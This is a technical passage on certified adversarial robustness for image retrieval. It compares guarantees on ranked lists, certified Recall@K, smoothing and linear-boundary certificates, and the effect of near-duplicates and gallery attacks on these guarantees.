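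Keeping the nearest image therefore does not guarantee keeping the top-K set, nor the reverse. Leino and Fredrikson (2021) make the same point about classifiers in *Relaxing Local Robustness*. A prediction can be robust for the single best label but not for the best two, so the second property is not a relaxation of the first. In the sketch, a shift of 0.06 can replace B with C in the top two but cannot remove A from first place. The top-4 set survives every shift below 0.100, although A can lose first place at 0.071. The whole order stays the same exactly when the top-K set is unchanged for every K.

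Two rows have the same number because their guarantees are equivalent when only the query changes. The top K has K places, so an image can leave only if another enters. The guarantees differ when the attacker alters the gallery. Two papers on text search, *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models* (2022) and *RobustMask* (2025), address this case and certify that no altered document from below rank K enters the top K. This stops a spammer from promoting his own page into the top K, but not from damaging a page that already ranks high.

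The limit on ranks is the most flexible of the seven. Setting $\alpha=0$ for the nearest image keeps that image first, and setting $\alpha=0$ for every image fixes the whole order. If the limit applies to only one image, with a larger $\alpha$, the attacker can still reorder all the others.

### Which of these researchers have adopted

Wu and colleagues chose to guarantee that the nearest image keeps its class, restricted to queries for which that class is right. They define the *minimum margin* of a query as its distance to the nearest wrong-class image minus its distance to the nearest right-class image. The margin is positive exactly when Recall@1 is 1, and their certificate, RetrievalGuard, proves that it stays positive under every perturbation within the certified radius. They note in the proof that the nearest image may change. Kakizaki and colleagues describe RetrievalGuard as guaranteeing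 that the top-1 result does not change, which is more than it proves. In the sketch, the nearest image would change at a shift of 0.071, and its class would change at 0.191.

Other papers consider stricter guarantees. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) certifies that the top-ranked caption stays the same when an image is used to search a fixed set of captions. Ghosh, Harikumar and Rana (2025), in *Robust Nearest Neighbour Retrieval Using Targeted Manifold Manipulation*, define a robustness radius within which the exact top-k set does not change. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) considers a demanding class-level condition, in which every relevant item keeps a similarity above a fixed threshold and every irrelevant item stays below it. Relevant items can then swap places, but none can fall below an irrelevant one. If the gallery holds exactly K relevant items, the top-K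 set cannot change.

The definition made specifically for ranks comes from Kakizaki, Fukuchi and Sakuma (2023), in *Certified Defense for Content Based Image Retrieval*, and their 2025 paper develops it further. An encoder is $(\ell_p,\alpha,\varepsilon)$-robust against query attacks, for a query $q$, an image $c_i$ and a gallery $C$, if

$$\bigl|\mathrm{Rank}(q+\delta,c_i,C)-\mathrm{Rank}(q,c_i,C)\bigr|\le\alpha\quad\text{for every }\delta\text{ with }\lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\varepsilon.$$

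The subscript $p$ names the norm, and the third argument of Rank names the gallery, which matters for the other half of the definition. For gallery attacks, the query stays as it is and each of the $N$ gallery images gets a perturbation of its own, so that the gallery becomes $\tilde C=\{c_1+\delta_1,\dots,c_N+\delta_N\}$. The requirement is then

$$\bigl|\mathrm{Rank}(q,c_i+\delta_i,\tilde C)-\mathrm{Rank}(q,c_i,C)\bigr|\le\alpha$$

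for all choices of perturbations with $\lVert\delta_j\rVert_p\le\varepsilon$.

This attacker is much more powerful than a seller with one photograph. He can push $c_i$ away from the query while pulling all its rivals closer, so each embedding has to cover only half of the gap between two images, whereas a seller who alters one image has to close the whole gap. A certificate under this definition therefore holds against any group of sellers, but a query may go uncertified even though no single seller could change its ranking.

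### What certified Recall@K measures

A limit on ranks does not say whether the results are any good. To connect the two, Kakizaki and colleagues define *certified Recall@K* as the share of test queries for which the gallery contains an image $c$ that

- has the same class as the query,
- ranks among the top K before any attack, and
- passes the test for $(\ell_p,\alpha,\varepsilon)$-robustness with $\alpha=K-\mathrm{Rank}(q,c,C)$.

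That choice of $\alpha$ is the number of places $c$ can fall without leaving the top K. An image in third place has $\alpha=7$ when K is 10.

So the score counts queries for which one particular correct image provably stays in the top K. This guarantees that the top K contains a correct image, but it is stricter than necessary, because if that image drops out, another correct image can take its place. In the sketch with K = 2, the best single candidate is A, which can drop out of the top two at a shift of 0.158. The top two still contain A or B until the shift reaches 0.211. Even a perfect test would therefore give a certified Recall@K below the share of queries whose ordinary recall is safe, and the tests researchers can run lower the certified figure further.

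At K = 1, the same name can refer to two different properties. Wu and colleagues report the share of queries whose nearest image has the right class and whose certified radius exceeds $r$, and they allow another image of that class to take first place. At K = 1, the definition of Kakizaki and colleagues sets $\alpha=0$ and requires the same image to stay first. For the query in the sketch, the two definitions give 0.191 and 0.071 respectively, so comparing the scores as if they measured the same property would be a mistake.

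The two-sided limit can count an improvement as a failure. With K = 10, a right-class image in eighth place has $\alpha=2$ and may move anywhere from rank 6 to rank 10. If a perturbation lifts it to fifth place, the condition fails even though the search has improved. For an image in tenth place, $\alpha=0$, so any rise is a failure. This can happen only if the image starts below the middle of the top K, that is, if $\mathrm{Rank}>(K+1)/2$. An image nearer the top would reach first place before it could rise by more than $\alpha$ places.

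For recall, the one-sided condition $\mathrm{Rank}(q+\delta,c)\le K$ would be enough, and dropping the other side of the test could only raise the certified score. The two-sided limit makes more sense for an image whose rank matters in both directions, such as a product that its owner may try to promote and competitors may try to demote.

### When the result is wrong before the attack

A guarantee that compares a ranked list with the list for the unaltered query can protect a mistake. If the nearest image to the unaltered query already shows the wrong product, the certificate can still guarantee that this image stays nearest, or that the whole order stays the same. Shen (2026) makes the same point in *When Imputation Changes the Nearest Neighbor* about a certificate for the label of a nearest neighbour. Shen searches sensor records with missing values, and his certificates cover every way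 of filling the gaps within given limits, much as the ones here cover every small change to an image.

The published scores give no credit for rankings that are stable but wrong. Wu and colleagues certify only queries with a positive margin and count the rest as failures, and certified Recall@K requires a right-class image in the top K before the query is perturbed. Both require the query's true class, which is known for a test set but not for a photograph a user has just uploaded. Leino and Fredrikson raise this objection to the top-k certificates of Jia and colleagues, which concern the true label, so it is unclear what to certify when that label is unknown.

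An operator with a labelled gallery can still prove that a bounded perturbation of an unlabelled query will not change the class of its nearest image. Shen's certificate does this by finding one gallery image that stays closer to the query than every image with a different label. For the content filter, this would prove that an attacker cannot change the verdict on a given picture. The proof would also hold for an unsafe picture that the filter had misclassified as safe before any attack.

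### Near-duplicates

Galleries contain many near-duplicates, such as two shots of one handbag taken a second apart. Their embeddings nearly coincide, so they are almost equally far from any query, and a tiny perturbation can swap their ranks. Users would not mind the swap, but it breaks a guarantee that the whole order stays fixed. It also breaks a guarantee on the nearest image if the two shots rank first and second, and a guarantee on the top-K set if they rank K and K + 1. A better proof technique cannot fix this, because in these cases the guarantees are false at almost any perturbation size.

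Ghosh and colleagues observe that when two gallery images are nearly the same distance from the query, the radius for an unchanged top-k set can be arbitrarily close to zero. They therefore argue for fine-tuning a network for each query and ranking gallery images by their response to a small added pattern. Their claim that this always gives a larger radius is not convincing, because the margin in their proof separates one class from the others for the query and does not by itself separate the k-th gallery image from the next.

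Changing to a class-level guarantee works better because it ignores swaps between images of the same class, so near-duplicates do no harm as long as their labels agree. Kakizaki and colleagues introduced the tolerance $\alpha$ because complete invariance can be too strict. Setting $\alpha=1$ allows two shots of the same handbag to swap places, but it also allows a swap with a wrong product, and with five near-duplicates the operator would need $\alpha=4$.

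Leino and Fredrikson offer two ideas for classifiers that suit ranked lists. Their *relaxed top-K robustness* requires the top-k set to stay unchanged for some k up to K, not necessarily K itself. A search engine could use this by ending the list wherever there is a wide enough gap. In the sketch, the top-3 set changes at a shift of 0.053 and the top-4 set only at 0.100, so showing a fourth result would make the list more robust. Their *affinity sets* are groups of labels that the designer declares interchangeable, and a set of predictions counts as robust only if it stays the same and lies within one group. A retrieval version could group near-duplicates and treat each group as one result. Someone would then have to decide which images belong together, and if they grouped carelessly, real attacks would count as harmless changes.

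### What happens as K grows

For recall, a longer list is easier to protect. A correct image drops out of the top K only if K other images get ahead of it, so when K is larger, the attacker has to raise images from farther down the list. Jia and colleagues saw the same effect with ImageNet labels, certifying more images for the top five than for first place. Kakizaki and colleagues also report higher certified recall for large K.

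The opposite is usually true of the exact top-K set. That set changes as soon as an image outside it moves closer to the query than an image inside it, so its robustness depends on the gap between the K-th distance $d_K$ and the next one, $d_{K+1}$. A rough calculation shows that this gap tends to be small.

Suppose that, around the query, the gallery embeddings are evenly spread in $m$ dimensions. Here $m$ is the *intrinsic dimension*, roughly the number of independent directions in which the embeddings really vary, and it can be much smaller than the number of entries in the vector. The volume of a ball of radius $r$ grows as $r^m$, so the number of images within distance $r$ is about $Ar^m$ for some constant $A$. It reaches K at distance $d_K$ and K + 1 at distance $d_{K+1}$:

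$$A\,d_K^{\,m}=K,\qquad A\,d_{K+1}^{\,m}=K+1.$$

Dividing the second equation by the first and taking the $m$-th root gives

$$\frac{d_{K+1}}{d_K}=\Bigl(1+\frac1K\Bigr)^{1/m}\approx1+\frac{1}{mK},\qquad\text{so}\qquad d_{K+1}-d_K\approx\frac{d_K}{mK}.$$

For $d_K=0.8$, $m=20$ and $K=10$, the typical gap is $0.8/200=0.004$.

This is a heuristic, and the values of $d_K$ and $m$ are illustrative. Real gaps also vary from query to query. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) treats the points as randomly scattered with constant density. The volumes between successive neighbours then follow an exponential distribution, so the ratio $d_{K+1}/d_K$ exceeds a number $t>1$ with probability $t^{-mK}$. With the same values, the average gap is again about 0.004, but half of all queries have a gap below 0.0028 and about one in ten below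 0.0004.

*PAGR* (2026) states that the top-k set stays intact if the gap is more than twice the largest change in any score. A gap of 0.004 therefore allows each distance to change by just under 0.002. For embeddings of length 1, that corresponds to turning the query's embedding by about a tenth of a degree. The condition is only slightly cautious, because moving the query's embedding by 0.0028 in the worst direction is enough to swap the two images if they lie at right angles as seen from the query, which is roughly typical in high dimensions.

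The next table applies the same formula to other values of K. The last column assumes that the gallery has only one right-class image and that this image ranks first. It shows how much closer the right-class image is to the query than the K-th nearest wrong-class image, and this lead protects the right-class image's place in the top K.

| K | Typical distance to the K-th image | Gap to the next image | Lead of the right image over the K-th wrong one |
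|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.0040 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.00045 | 0.19 |

At K = 1 the two guarantees coincide, but at K = 100 the lead is about 400 times the gap. The term "certified top-K robustness" could refer to either guarantee, and the results would move in opposite directions as K increased. Certifying the order within the list is harder still, because keeping the first ten images in order and the eleventh out requires all ten gaps to hold, and the smallest of them is typically about 0.0007.

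Denti and colleagues warn that the assumption of even spread may break down where points are scarce, and that this is more likely in high dimensions. Metric learning also makes the spread uneven by design, since it groups images by class. Stanford Online Products has about five photographs per product, so with a good encoder there may be a wide gap around the fifth place. The boundary after the tenth place would then fall among wrong products, and the training objective does not reward keeping those at clearly different distances from the query. An exact top-K guarantee is therefore most realistic when K matches the number of relevant images, which varies by query.

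Another way to handle the small gaps is to return more than K images. Shen computes a candidate set that is guaranteed to contain every possible top-k result, whatever the missing values were. For images, if we know that no distance can change by more than $h$, we can do the same by keeping every gallery image within $d_K+2h$ of the query. Under the even-spread assumption, this set has about $K(1+2h/d_K)^m$ members. With the values above and K = 10, that is 11 images for $h=0.002$ and 27 for $h=0.02$, which a user could still look through. For $h=0.1$ it is about 870.

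## Whether the classifier's proof applies to a ranked list

Papers on certified retrieval usually begin by explaining why the proofs for classifiers do not carry over. Wu and colleagues note that randomized smoothing counts votes, but an encoder returns a vector of real numbers, and they find it unclear how to vote on that. An encoder run on 100,000 noisy copies of a query would return practically 100,000 different vectors, each with one vote. They also note that smoothing was not designed for the next step, in which a search engine compares distances to find the nearest neighbour. Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning*, raise a similar problem for models that classify by distance to a typical example of each class. They write that smoothing relies heavily on class probabilities, which such models do not produce.

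Kakizaki and colleagues conclude that classifier certificates cannot be used directly for image retrieval, where an attacker wants to change ranks rather than a label. The certificates test whether the winning class's lead in score or vote share stays positive, but ranks depend on distances between embeddings.

Both arguments are correct about an encoder on its own, but the user of a search engine sees a list of stored images, not the embedding. "This image is among the first ten" is either true or false, just like "this is a picture of a dog". The difference in goals is also smaller than it sounds. In the slides for their conference talk, Wu and colleagues define the attacker's aim as making the nearest neighbour an image of a different class from the query, which is an attack on a label. Deciding whether the proofs apply therefore requires checking their premises.

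### Outputs that change from day to day

The designer of a classifier knows its labels in advance, so he can train it until its ten classes are well separated. When he trains an encoder, he doesn't know what the gallery will contain, and nothing in the training forces apart two products that a shop will start selling next year. Kakizaki and colleagues test a network trained for certified classification to show that such training is not enough for retrieval.

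Adding a single image can invalidate an existing certificate. In the sketch with five points, photograph A is nearest to the query, at distance 1.00, and stays nearest under any shift of the query's embedding shorter than 0.071. Suppose a seller uploads a sixth photograph with embedding (0, −1.01). A is still first, but now a shift of 0.007 can dislodge it. If the new photograph had been at distance 0.99, A would have lost first place without any attack.

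How often this happens depends on how fast the gallery grows. If the new images are of the same kind as the old ones, every image in the enlarged gallery is equally likely to be the nearest to a given query. When the gallery grows by 1%, about 1% of queries therefore get a new nearest image. The top ten changes for about 9.5% of queries, because a new image can take any of the ten places. If a shop adds 1% to its stock every day, most of its certified top-ten results would be out of date within a month.

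Changes to the gallery are less of a problem if an operator computes the certificate when the query arrives, because the gallery then only has to stay the same during the computation. Stored certificates and certified scores measured on last month's gallery do go out of date. The practical obstacle is computing time. Wu and colleagues needed about three minutes on one graphics card to process 100,000 noisy copies of a single image, which is too long for a shopper to wait.

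Classifier proofs also need a usable margin, and the gaps in a ranked list are small mainly because the guarantee has to separate two neighbours in a long list. A classifier's certificate for its first choice never has to do this. The size of the gallery matters less. Stored images do crowd together more than classes, since ImageNet has a thousand classes while a product gallery can hold a hundred thousand photographs, many of them of the same thing. But in the earlier example with 20 dimensions, ten times as many images would shrink all distances by only about 11%, reducing the gap after the tenth place from 0.004 to about 0.0036.

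### The gallery as the last layer of a classifier

The objection about distances has a short answer. Write $z$ for the embedding of the query and $c$ for the embedding of a gallery image. The squared distance between them is

$$\lVert z-c\rVert_2^2=\lVert z\rVert_2^2-2\,z\cdot c+\lVert c\rVert_2^2.$$

The first term is the same for every gallery image, so it has no effect on the ranking. Dropping it and dividing the rest by −2 gives each image a score,

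$$s_c(z)=z\cdot c-\tfrac12\lVert c\rVert_2^2,$$

and the nearest image is the one with the highest score. The last layer of an ordinary classifier computes exactly this kind of number, with a vector of weights and an offset for each class. An encoder followed by a search through $N$ images is therefore a classifier with $N$ classes, whose last-layer weights are the embeddings of the gallery.

The scores for the five-point sketch reproduce the rankings from before and after the shift of 0.2 to the left.

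| Gallery image | Score at (0, 0) | Rank | Score at (−0.2, 0) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.500 | 1 | −0.700 | 3 |
| B | −0.640 | 2 | −0.480 | 1 |
| C | −0.765 | 3 | −0.825 | 4 |
| D | −0.865 | 4 | −0.605 | 2 |
| E | −1.125 | 5 | −1.305 | 5 |

Comparing two images is now a linear condition on the query's embedding. Image $c_1$ is nearer than $c_2$ if

$$z\cdot(c_1-c_2)>\tfrac12\bigl(\lVert c_1\rVert_2^2-\lVert c_2\rVert_2^2\bigr),$$

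which places $z$ on one side of a flat boundary halfway between them. The shortest shift of the embedding that reaches the boundary has length

$$\rho=\frac{\lVert z-c_2\rVert_2^2-\lVert z-c_1\rVert_2^2}{2\,\lVert c_1-c_2\rVert_2}.$$

*Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) uses this formula for classifiers that copy the label of the nearest of several stored examples, or *prototypes*. Voráček and Hein note that a nearest-neighbour classifier is the special case in which every training image is a prototype. An earlier paper, *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (2019), describes itself as the first to prove such bounds for nearest-neighbour methods. The formula stays the same when a gallery replaces the prototypes.

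Wu and colleagues use a cruder rule, which allows the embedding to move by half the difference between the two distances. Their paper and that of Voráček and Hein appeared at the same conference, and the second contains a proof that the flat boundary never gives a smaller radius than the half-margin rule. The reason is visible if we call the two distances $d_1$ and $d_2$ and factor the numerator:

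$$\rho=\frac{d_2-d_1}{2}\cdot\frac{d_1+d_2}{\lVert c_1-c_2\rVert_2}.$$

By the triangle inequality, the second factor is at least 1. In the sketch, suppose A and B show the right product and we want the nearest image to keep its class. The half-margin rule then certifies shifts up to 0.118, while the true limit, given by the boundaries, is 0.191.

The difference is much larger for near-duplicates. Take two gallery images at distances 0.800 and 0.802 from the query, whose embeddings are 0.01 apart. The half-margin rule allows a shift of 0.001, but the query has to move by 0.16 to reach the boundary, the plane where both images are equally distant. Moving the query changes both distances by almost the same amount, so a small difference in distance alone does not make near-duplicates easy to swap. They swap easily only if the query is close to that plane.

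#### Using a classifier's methods on it

Once the search is a linear layer, methods for certifying classifiers can treat it like any other. Interval bound propagation, for example, yields a midpoint $\mu_i$ and a half-width $r_i$ for each entry of the query's embedding. Merging the last layer with the comparison, as Gowal and colleagues do for classes, gives the test

$$\mu\cdot(c_1-c_2)-\sum_i r_i\,|c_{1,i}-c_{2,i}|>\tfrac12\bigl(\lVert c_1\rVert_2^2-\lVert c_2\rVert_2^2\bigr).$$

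If the merged test holds, no perturbation within the limit can put $c_2$ ahead of $c_1$. Suppose the embedding has 128 entries, each of which may move by 0.01 in either direction from its clean value. Each distance can then change by as much as 0.11, so comparing the highest possible value of one with the lowest possible value of the other could not certify the order of the two near-duplicates. The merged test still certifies it, because the entries of $c_1-c_2$ are tiny and the sum is at most about 0.0011, which is less than the lead of 0.0016.

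If all gallery embeddings have length 1, the offsets are equal and only the sign of $z\cdot(c_1-c_2)$ matters. Scaling the query's embedding to length 1 does not change that sign. A certificate can therefore leave out this scaling, the encoder's last step, which would otherwise loosen the intervals.

*Feature-Space Smoothing* applies the same boundary to retrieval, with a fixed set of captions as the gallery and embeddings of length 1. If the query has similarities $a_1$ and $a_2$ to two captions, and the captions have similarity $\kappa$ to each other, the query's embedding can safely turn through an angle whose sine is $(a_1-a_2)/\sqrt{2(1-\kappa)}$. For a similarity difference $a_1-a_2$ of 0.01 between two unrelated captions with $\kappa=0.2$, the safe angle is less than half a degree. For two nearly identical captions with $\kappa=0.99$, the same difference gives a safe angle of about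 4 degrees.

We can also protect positions other than first place this way. Suppose an image ranks third and we want it to stay in the top ten. It can only drop out if at least eight images from behind overtake it, so it is enough to measure the distance to its boundary with each image behind it and take the eighth smallest. In the sketch with K = 2, the boundaries between A and the images behind it lie at 0.071, 0.158, 0.191 and 0.519. The second smallest, 0.158, matches the exact limit for A. Keeping the whole top-K set fixed requires checking $K(N-K)$ boundaries, or 9,900 for the top ten of a thousand images, which is a trivial amount of computation.

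The classifier's proof therefore applies when the query is perturbed and the gallery is fixed, even though retrieval depends on distances rather than scores. However, a certification method that works poorly on classifiers will not improve when gallery images replace the last layer. Interval bounds certified only about 6% of downsampled ImageNet images at the smallest perturbation limit. Voráček and Hein avoid the network by measuring distances between raw pixels. This works well on handwritten digits, but they say that such classifiers are not competitive on the small colour images of CIFAR-10. A search engine for photographs needs an encoder, and certifying its results requires a bound on how far the encoder's output can move.

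### Voting on yes or no

Wu and colleagues' objection was that there is nothing to vote on. There is, if the question has a yes-or-no answer. Pick a gallery image $c$, make many noisy copies of the query, run an ordinary search for each copy, and count how often $c$ is among the K nearest. Its share is

$$p_c=\mathbb P\bigl(c\in T_K(q+\eta)\bigr),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I).$$

Deciding whether an image is in the top K for a query is a two-class classification problem, and Cohen's theorem holds for any classifier. If $p_c$ is above one half, it stays above one half for every perturbation of the query with an $\ell_2$ norm below $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_c)$. An image that appears in the top K in 95% of the noisy searches has a certified radius of $1.64\sigma$, or 0.82 for $\sigma=0.5$.

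The certificate covers a new search engine, which returns every image with a share above one half. Each noisy search returns $K$ images, so the shares of all the gallery images add up to $K$. If $M$ images each have a share above one half, their shares add up to more than $M/2$, so $M$ is less than $2K$. With $K = 10$, the user gets at most 19 results, and may get fewer than ten or none at all.

Images that appear in fewer than half of the noisy searches have a radius too. For example, an image that appears in 20% of them stays out of the results for perturbations up to $0.84\sigma$. The set of results is therefore guaranteed not to change for perturbations within the smallest radius over the whole gallery, though their order may.

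When only the class of the result matters, each noisy copy can vote for the class of its nearest gallery image, and the system returns the class with the most votes. This is a smoothed nearest-neighbour classifier, so Cohen's certificate applies unchanged. It would suit the content filter that Croce and colleagues attacked. For a test query whose class we know, we can also vote on whether the top K contains at least one image of that class, which is what Recall@K counts. This certificate guarantees that more than half of the noisy searches succeed, but any single one may fail. If 95% of noisy searches succeed before the attack and the attacker's perturbation has size $\sigma$, the chance that one noisy search succeeds could fall to about 74%.

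#### A published version for labels

*MultiGuard* (Jia, Qu and Gong, 2022) applies this kind of vote to pictures that contain several objects and so have several correct labels. The base classifier names $k'$ labels for each noisy copy, and the smoothed classifier returns the $k$ labels named most often. The paper certifies how many of the correct labels must remain among those $k$. Cohen's theorem is the case $k=k'=1$, and the top-k certificate of Jia and colleagues is the case $k'=1$. The proof uses only the share of noisy copies for which the base classifier names each label, the fact that these shares add up to $k'$, and the size of the noise, so we can replace the labels with gallery images and the base classifier with a search.

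Returning a fixed number of results also removes the requirement that an image appear in more than half of the searches. To push $c$ out of the K results, the attacker has to get K rivals ahead of it, and at least one of them must come from outside the K − 1 strongest. If $p_{(K)}$ is the share of the K-th strongest rival, $c$ is therefore safe up to

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_c)-\Phi^{-1}(p_{(K)})\Bigr).$$

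If an image has a share of 40% and its tenth-strongest rival has 10%, the image is certain to stay among the ten results for perturbations up to $0.51\sigma$, although it would never appear under the majority rule.

*MultiGuard* improves on this by considering the correct labels together. An attacker may be able to push out either of two labels but not both with the same perturbation, and separate certificates for each label cannot show that. On VOC 2007, a set of photographs with 20 kinds of object, the method certified that on average at least 66.4% of the correct labels stay among the three returned, for perturbations up to 0.5. Applying the older top-k certificate to one label at a time gave 51.6%. A gallery with several photographs of the right product poses the same problem, so a joint certificate for "at least one of these stays" should help there. How much it would help is uncertain,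 because the largest label set in those experiments had 81 entries.

The experiments also showed that assigning more labels to each copy (a larger $k'$) raised the scores without an attack but made them fall faster as the perturbation grew.

#### The price in searches

Every noisy copy needs its own search, so a certificate based on 100,000 copies takes 100,000 searches. Wu and colleagues average the noisy embeddings and search once with the result. In most galleries, the extra searches add relatively little computation. Comparing a query with $N$ embeddings of 128 entries takes $128N$ multiplications, whereas a ResNet-50 needs about 4 billion to compute one embedding. Searching therefore takes more computation than embedding only when the gallery exceeds about 30 million images. In smaller galleries, most of the computation goes into running the encoder on noisy copies, which both methods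 have to do.

### How images lose votes to each other

Suppose that a shop has three near-identical photographs of the bag in the query, and every noisy copy has one of the three as its nearest image. If each photograph wins equally often, each has a third of the votes. None has a majority, and none leads the others, so Cohen's formula gives

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\Bigl(\Phi^{-1}\bigl(\tfrac13\bigr)-\Phi^{-1}\bigl(\tfrac13\bigr)\Bigr)=0.$$

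The search is almost perfectly reliable from the shopper's point of view, but there is no certificate for the nearest image. In the linear example, the near-duplicates kept a positive margin because the shift was small compared with the distance to the boundary between them. Noise large enough to give a useful radius may move the embedding back and forth across that boundary.

The loss depends on where the list ends. If the same three photographs always fill the first three places in random order, voting on the top two gives each a share of two thirds and a radius of $0.43\sigma$, while voting on the top three gives each a share of nearly 100%. Voting on the class of the nearest image also avoids the loss, because all three photographs count towards the same total. However, this combined vote does not help someone, such as a seller, who wants a guarantee for one particular photograph.

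Near-duplicates are an extreme case of crowding. Suppose 40 near-duplicate images fill the ten places, and noise makes each equally likely to appear. Each then appears in 25% of the lists, so the engine returns nothing under the majority rule. Less noise would make the lists more alike, but it would also shrink the certified radius, which is proportional to $\sigma$. A classifier faces the same trade-off, but its votes are split among far fewer outputs.

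#### Most often nearest is not the same as near

The existing top-k certificate holds for a retrieval system that treats each gallery image as a label, but it covers a different list from the original ranked list. Each noisy copy of the query votes only for its nearest image, and the results are the $k$ images with the most votes, so an image that comes second in every search gets no votes.

Adding a second photograph of A's product to the sketch at (1.05, 0), directly behind A as seen from the query, shows how this can go wrong. Its distance is 1.05, so it ranks second, ahead of B at 1.13. But it becomes the nearest image only if the query moves more than 1.02 to the right. If noise moves each coordinate of the embedding by typically 0.05, A gets about 92% of the votes, B gets most of the rest, and the new photograph gets practically none. The two results with the most votes are therefore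 A and B. Counting how often each image appears in the top two corrects this, since the new photograph appears there in about 81% of the noisy searches and B in only about 19%.

Even this vote does not exactly reproduce the ranking by distance. An image's share of the vote depends on how its rivals are arranged around the query as well as on how far away they are, and two images that are in the top K for every copy have equal shares even if their distances differ. *MultiGuard*, like the earlier top-k certificate, certifies only membership in the list, not the order within it.

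#### Estimating many shares at once

Certifying the whole set of results requires estimating a share for every gallery image, and each estimate has a small chance of being wrong. *MultiGuard*, like the earlier top-k certificate, divides the permitted chance of error by the number of estimates, so the certificates weaken as the gallery grows.

The gallery's size is a weak objection to voting, because correcting for it reduces the certified radius only slightly. Suppose an image appears in 95,000 of 100,000 noisy searches and we accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of error. The certified radius is $1.62\sigma$ if that allowance covers this image alone, and $1.60\sigma$ if it has to cover a million images. An image that never appears in the searches has a share of at most about 0.0002, even after the correction for a million images, so we can safely exclude it.

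It is a stronger objection when a method has to estimate the distances themselves. Kakizaki and colleagues estimate an average of half the distance to each image, and their allowance for sampling error is

$$t=\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2N}{\beta}},$$

where $n$ is the number of noisy copies, $N$ the size of the gallery and $\beta$ the permitted chance of error. For 100,000 copies and $\beta=0.01$, this is 0.0078 for a thousand images and 0.0098 for a million. The growth is again slow, but the allowance is too large from the start. A typical gap of 0.004 after the tenth place is 0.002 on their halved scale, and telling two such images apart requires a gap of at least $2t$. Even for a thousand images, that would take about six million noisy copies.

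### When the attacker can change the gallery

So far, only the query has changed. Classifier certificates apply in that case as long as the gallery stays fixed during the computation, although the radii may be small and the guarantee may cover a somewhat different list. The claim that they do not apply is much closer to the truth when the attacker changes stored images, because the embeddings of those images are the last-layer weights, and every classifier proof assumes that the attacker does not change the weights.

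Cohen's theorem still applies if the attacker alters one photograph in the gallery instead of the query. For a fixed query, "this photograph is in the top K" is a yes-or-no function of that photograph's pixels, so the operator can add noise to the stored photograph and use the theorem as before. If 95% of the noisy copies get the same answer, the radius is again $1.64\sigma$. The operator has only the version that the seller uploaded, but every image within the radius of that version gets the same answer, including the original if the seller changed it by less than the radius.

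This no longer works when many images change at once, as Kakizaki and colleagues allow in their definition of a gallery attack. The operator could treat the whole gallery as a single input and add noise to all of it, but the limit per image would then shrink as the gallery grows. If each of $N$ images changes by $\varepsilon$, the joint change has an $\ell_2$ size of $\varepsilon\sqrt N$, so the limit per image is the certified radius divided by $\sqrt N$. For a thousand images, $\sigma=0.5$ and a share of 95%, this leaves 0.026 per image instead of 0.82. A thousand images with 100,000 noisy copies each would also require 100 million runs of the encoder, which would take about 50 hours at the speed Wu and colleagues report. The operator could reuse the stored embeddings for later queries but would have to process every new image in the same way.

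New images raise a further difficulty, because a limit on perturbations does not cover images added to the gallery. The equivalent for a classifier would be an attacker who adds classes. The damage from images added without malicious intent is easy to assess. With the linear test, a new image adds one boundary to each comparison, and the operator only has to check whether it lies closer than the existing ones. With votes, a new image that enters the top K of a noisy search pushes exactly one image out, so no image can lose a larger share than the new one gains. If a new image appears in 2% of the noisy searches, an image with a share of 95% still has at least 93%, and its radius falls from $1.64\sigma$ to no less than $1.48\sigma$. The operator can check this without running the encoder on the query again if they have kept the 100,000 noisy embeddings, which take up about 51 megabytes per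 query.

If an attacker uploads images that are much closer to the query than anything honest sellers offer, only the number of uploads limits the harm. Each upload can push another image down by at most one place, so an image in third place stays in the top ten after any seven uploads. The same is true if the attacker instead alters seven other stored images in any way. This guarantee holds without noise or a bound on the encoder, but it protects only the images that the attacker leaves alone and doesn't stop his own images from taking first place.

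## Certifying retrieval by bounding how far an embedding can move

If we know how far a perturbation can move the query's embedding, we can check the ranked list with simple geometry. But a useful limit on that movement is hard to get for an ordinary encoder. One option is to build the encoder from layers that cannot increase distances, but Wu and colleagues consider such networks hard to train. Their method, RetrievalGuard, keeps an existing encoder and averages its output over noisy copies of the input.

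### Averaging instead of voting

RetrievalGuard replaces the embedding $h(x)$ of an image with

$$g(x)=\mathbb E\bigl[h(x+\eta)\bigr],\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I).$$

The average of many vectors is again a vector, so the search engine can compare distances as before, and nothing has to be put to a vote. If no embedding is longer than $F$, then

$$\lVert g(x+\delta)-g(x)\rVert_2\le 2F\left(2\Phi\!\left(\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{2\sigma}\right)-1\right).$$

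The noisy copies of $x$ and those of $x+\delta$ form two overlapping clouds. The overlap contributes equally to both average embeddings. The remaining share of each cloud is $2\Phi(\lVert\delta\rVert_2/2\sigma)-1$. The averages differ most when the embeddings in one cloud's remaining share all point one way and those in the other's all point the opposite way, each with length $F$. For $F=1$ and a perturbation of $0.1\sigma$, the share is 4%, so the average moves by at most $2 \times 0.04 = 0.08$.

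Wu and colleagues show that the embeddings of some encoders do move this far. One such encoder returns one vector on one side of a plane and its opposite on the other. No method that uses only $\sigma$ and $F$ can therefore prove a smaller limit on the movement.

The rest of the argument uses the half-margin rule. Let $d$ be the query's minimum margin, the lead of the nearest right-class image over the nearest wrong-class one, measured from $g(x)$. If the query's embedding moves by less than $d/2$, every distance changes by less than $d/2$, so a right-class image stays nearest. Setting the limit on movement equal to $d/2$ and solving for the size of the perturbation gives the certified radius,

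$$R=2\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac12+\frac{d}{8F}\right).$$

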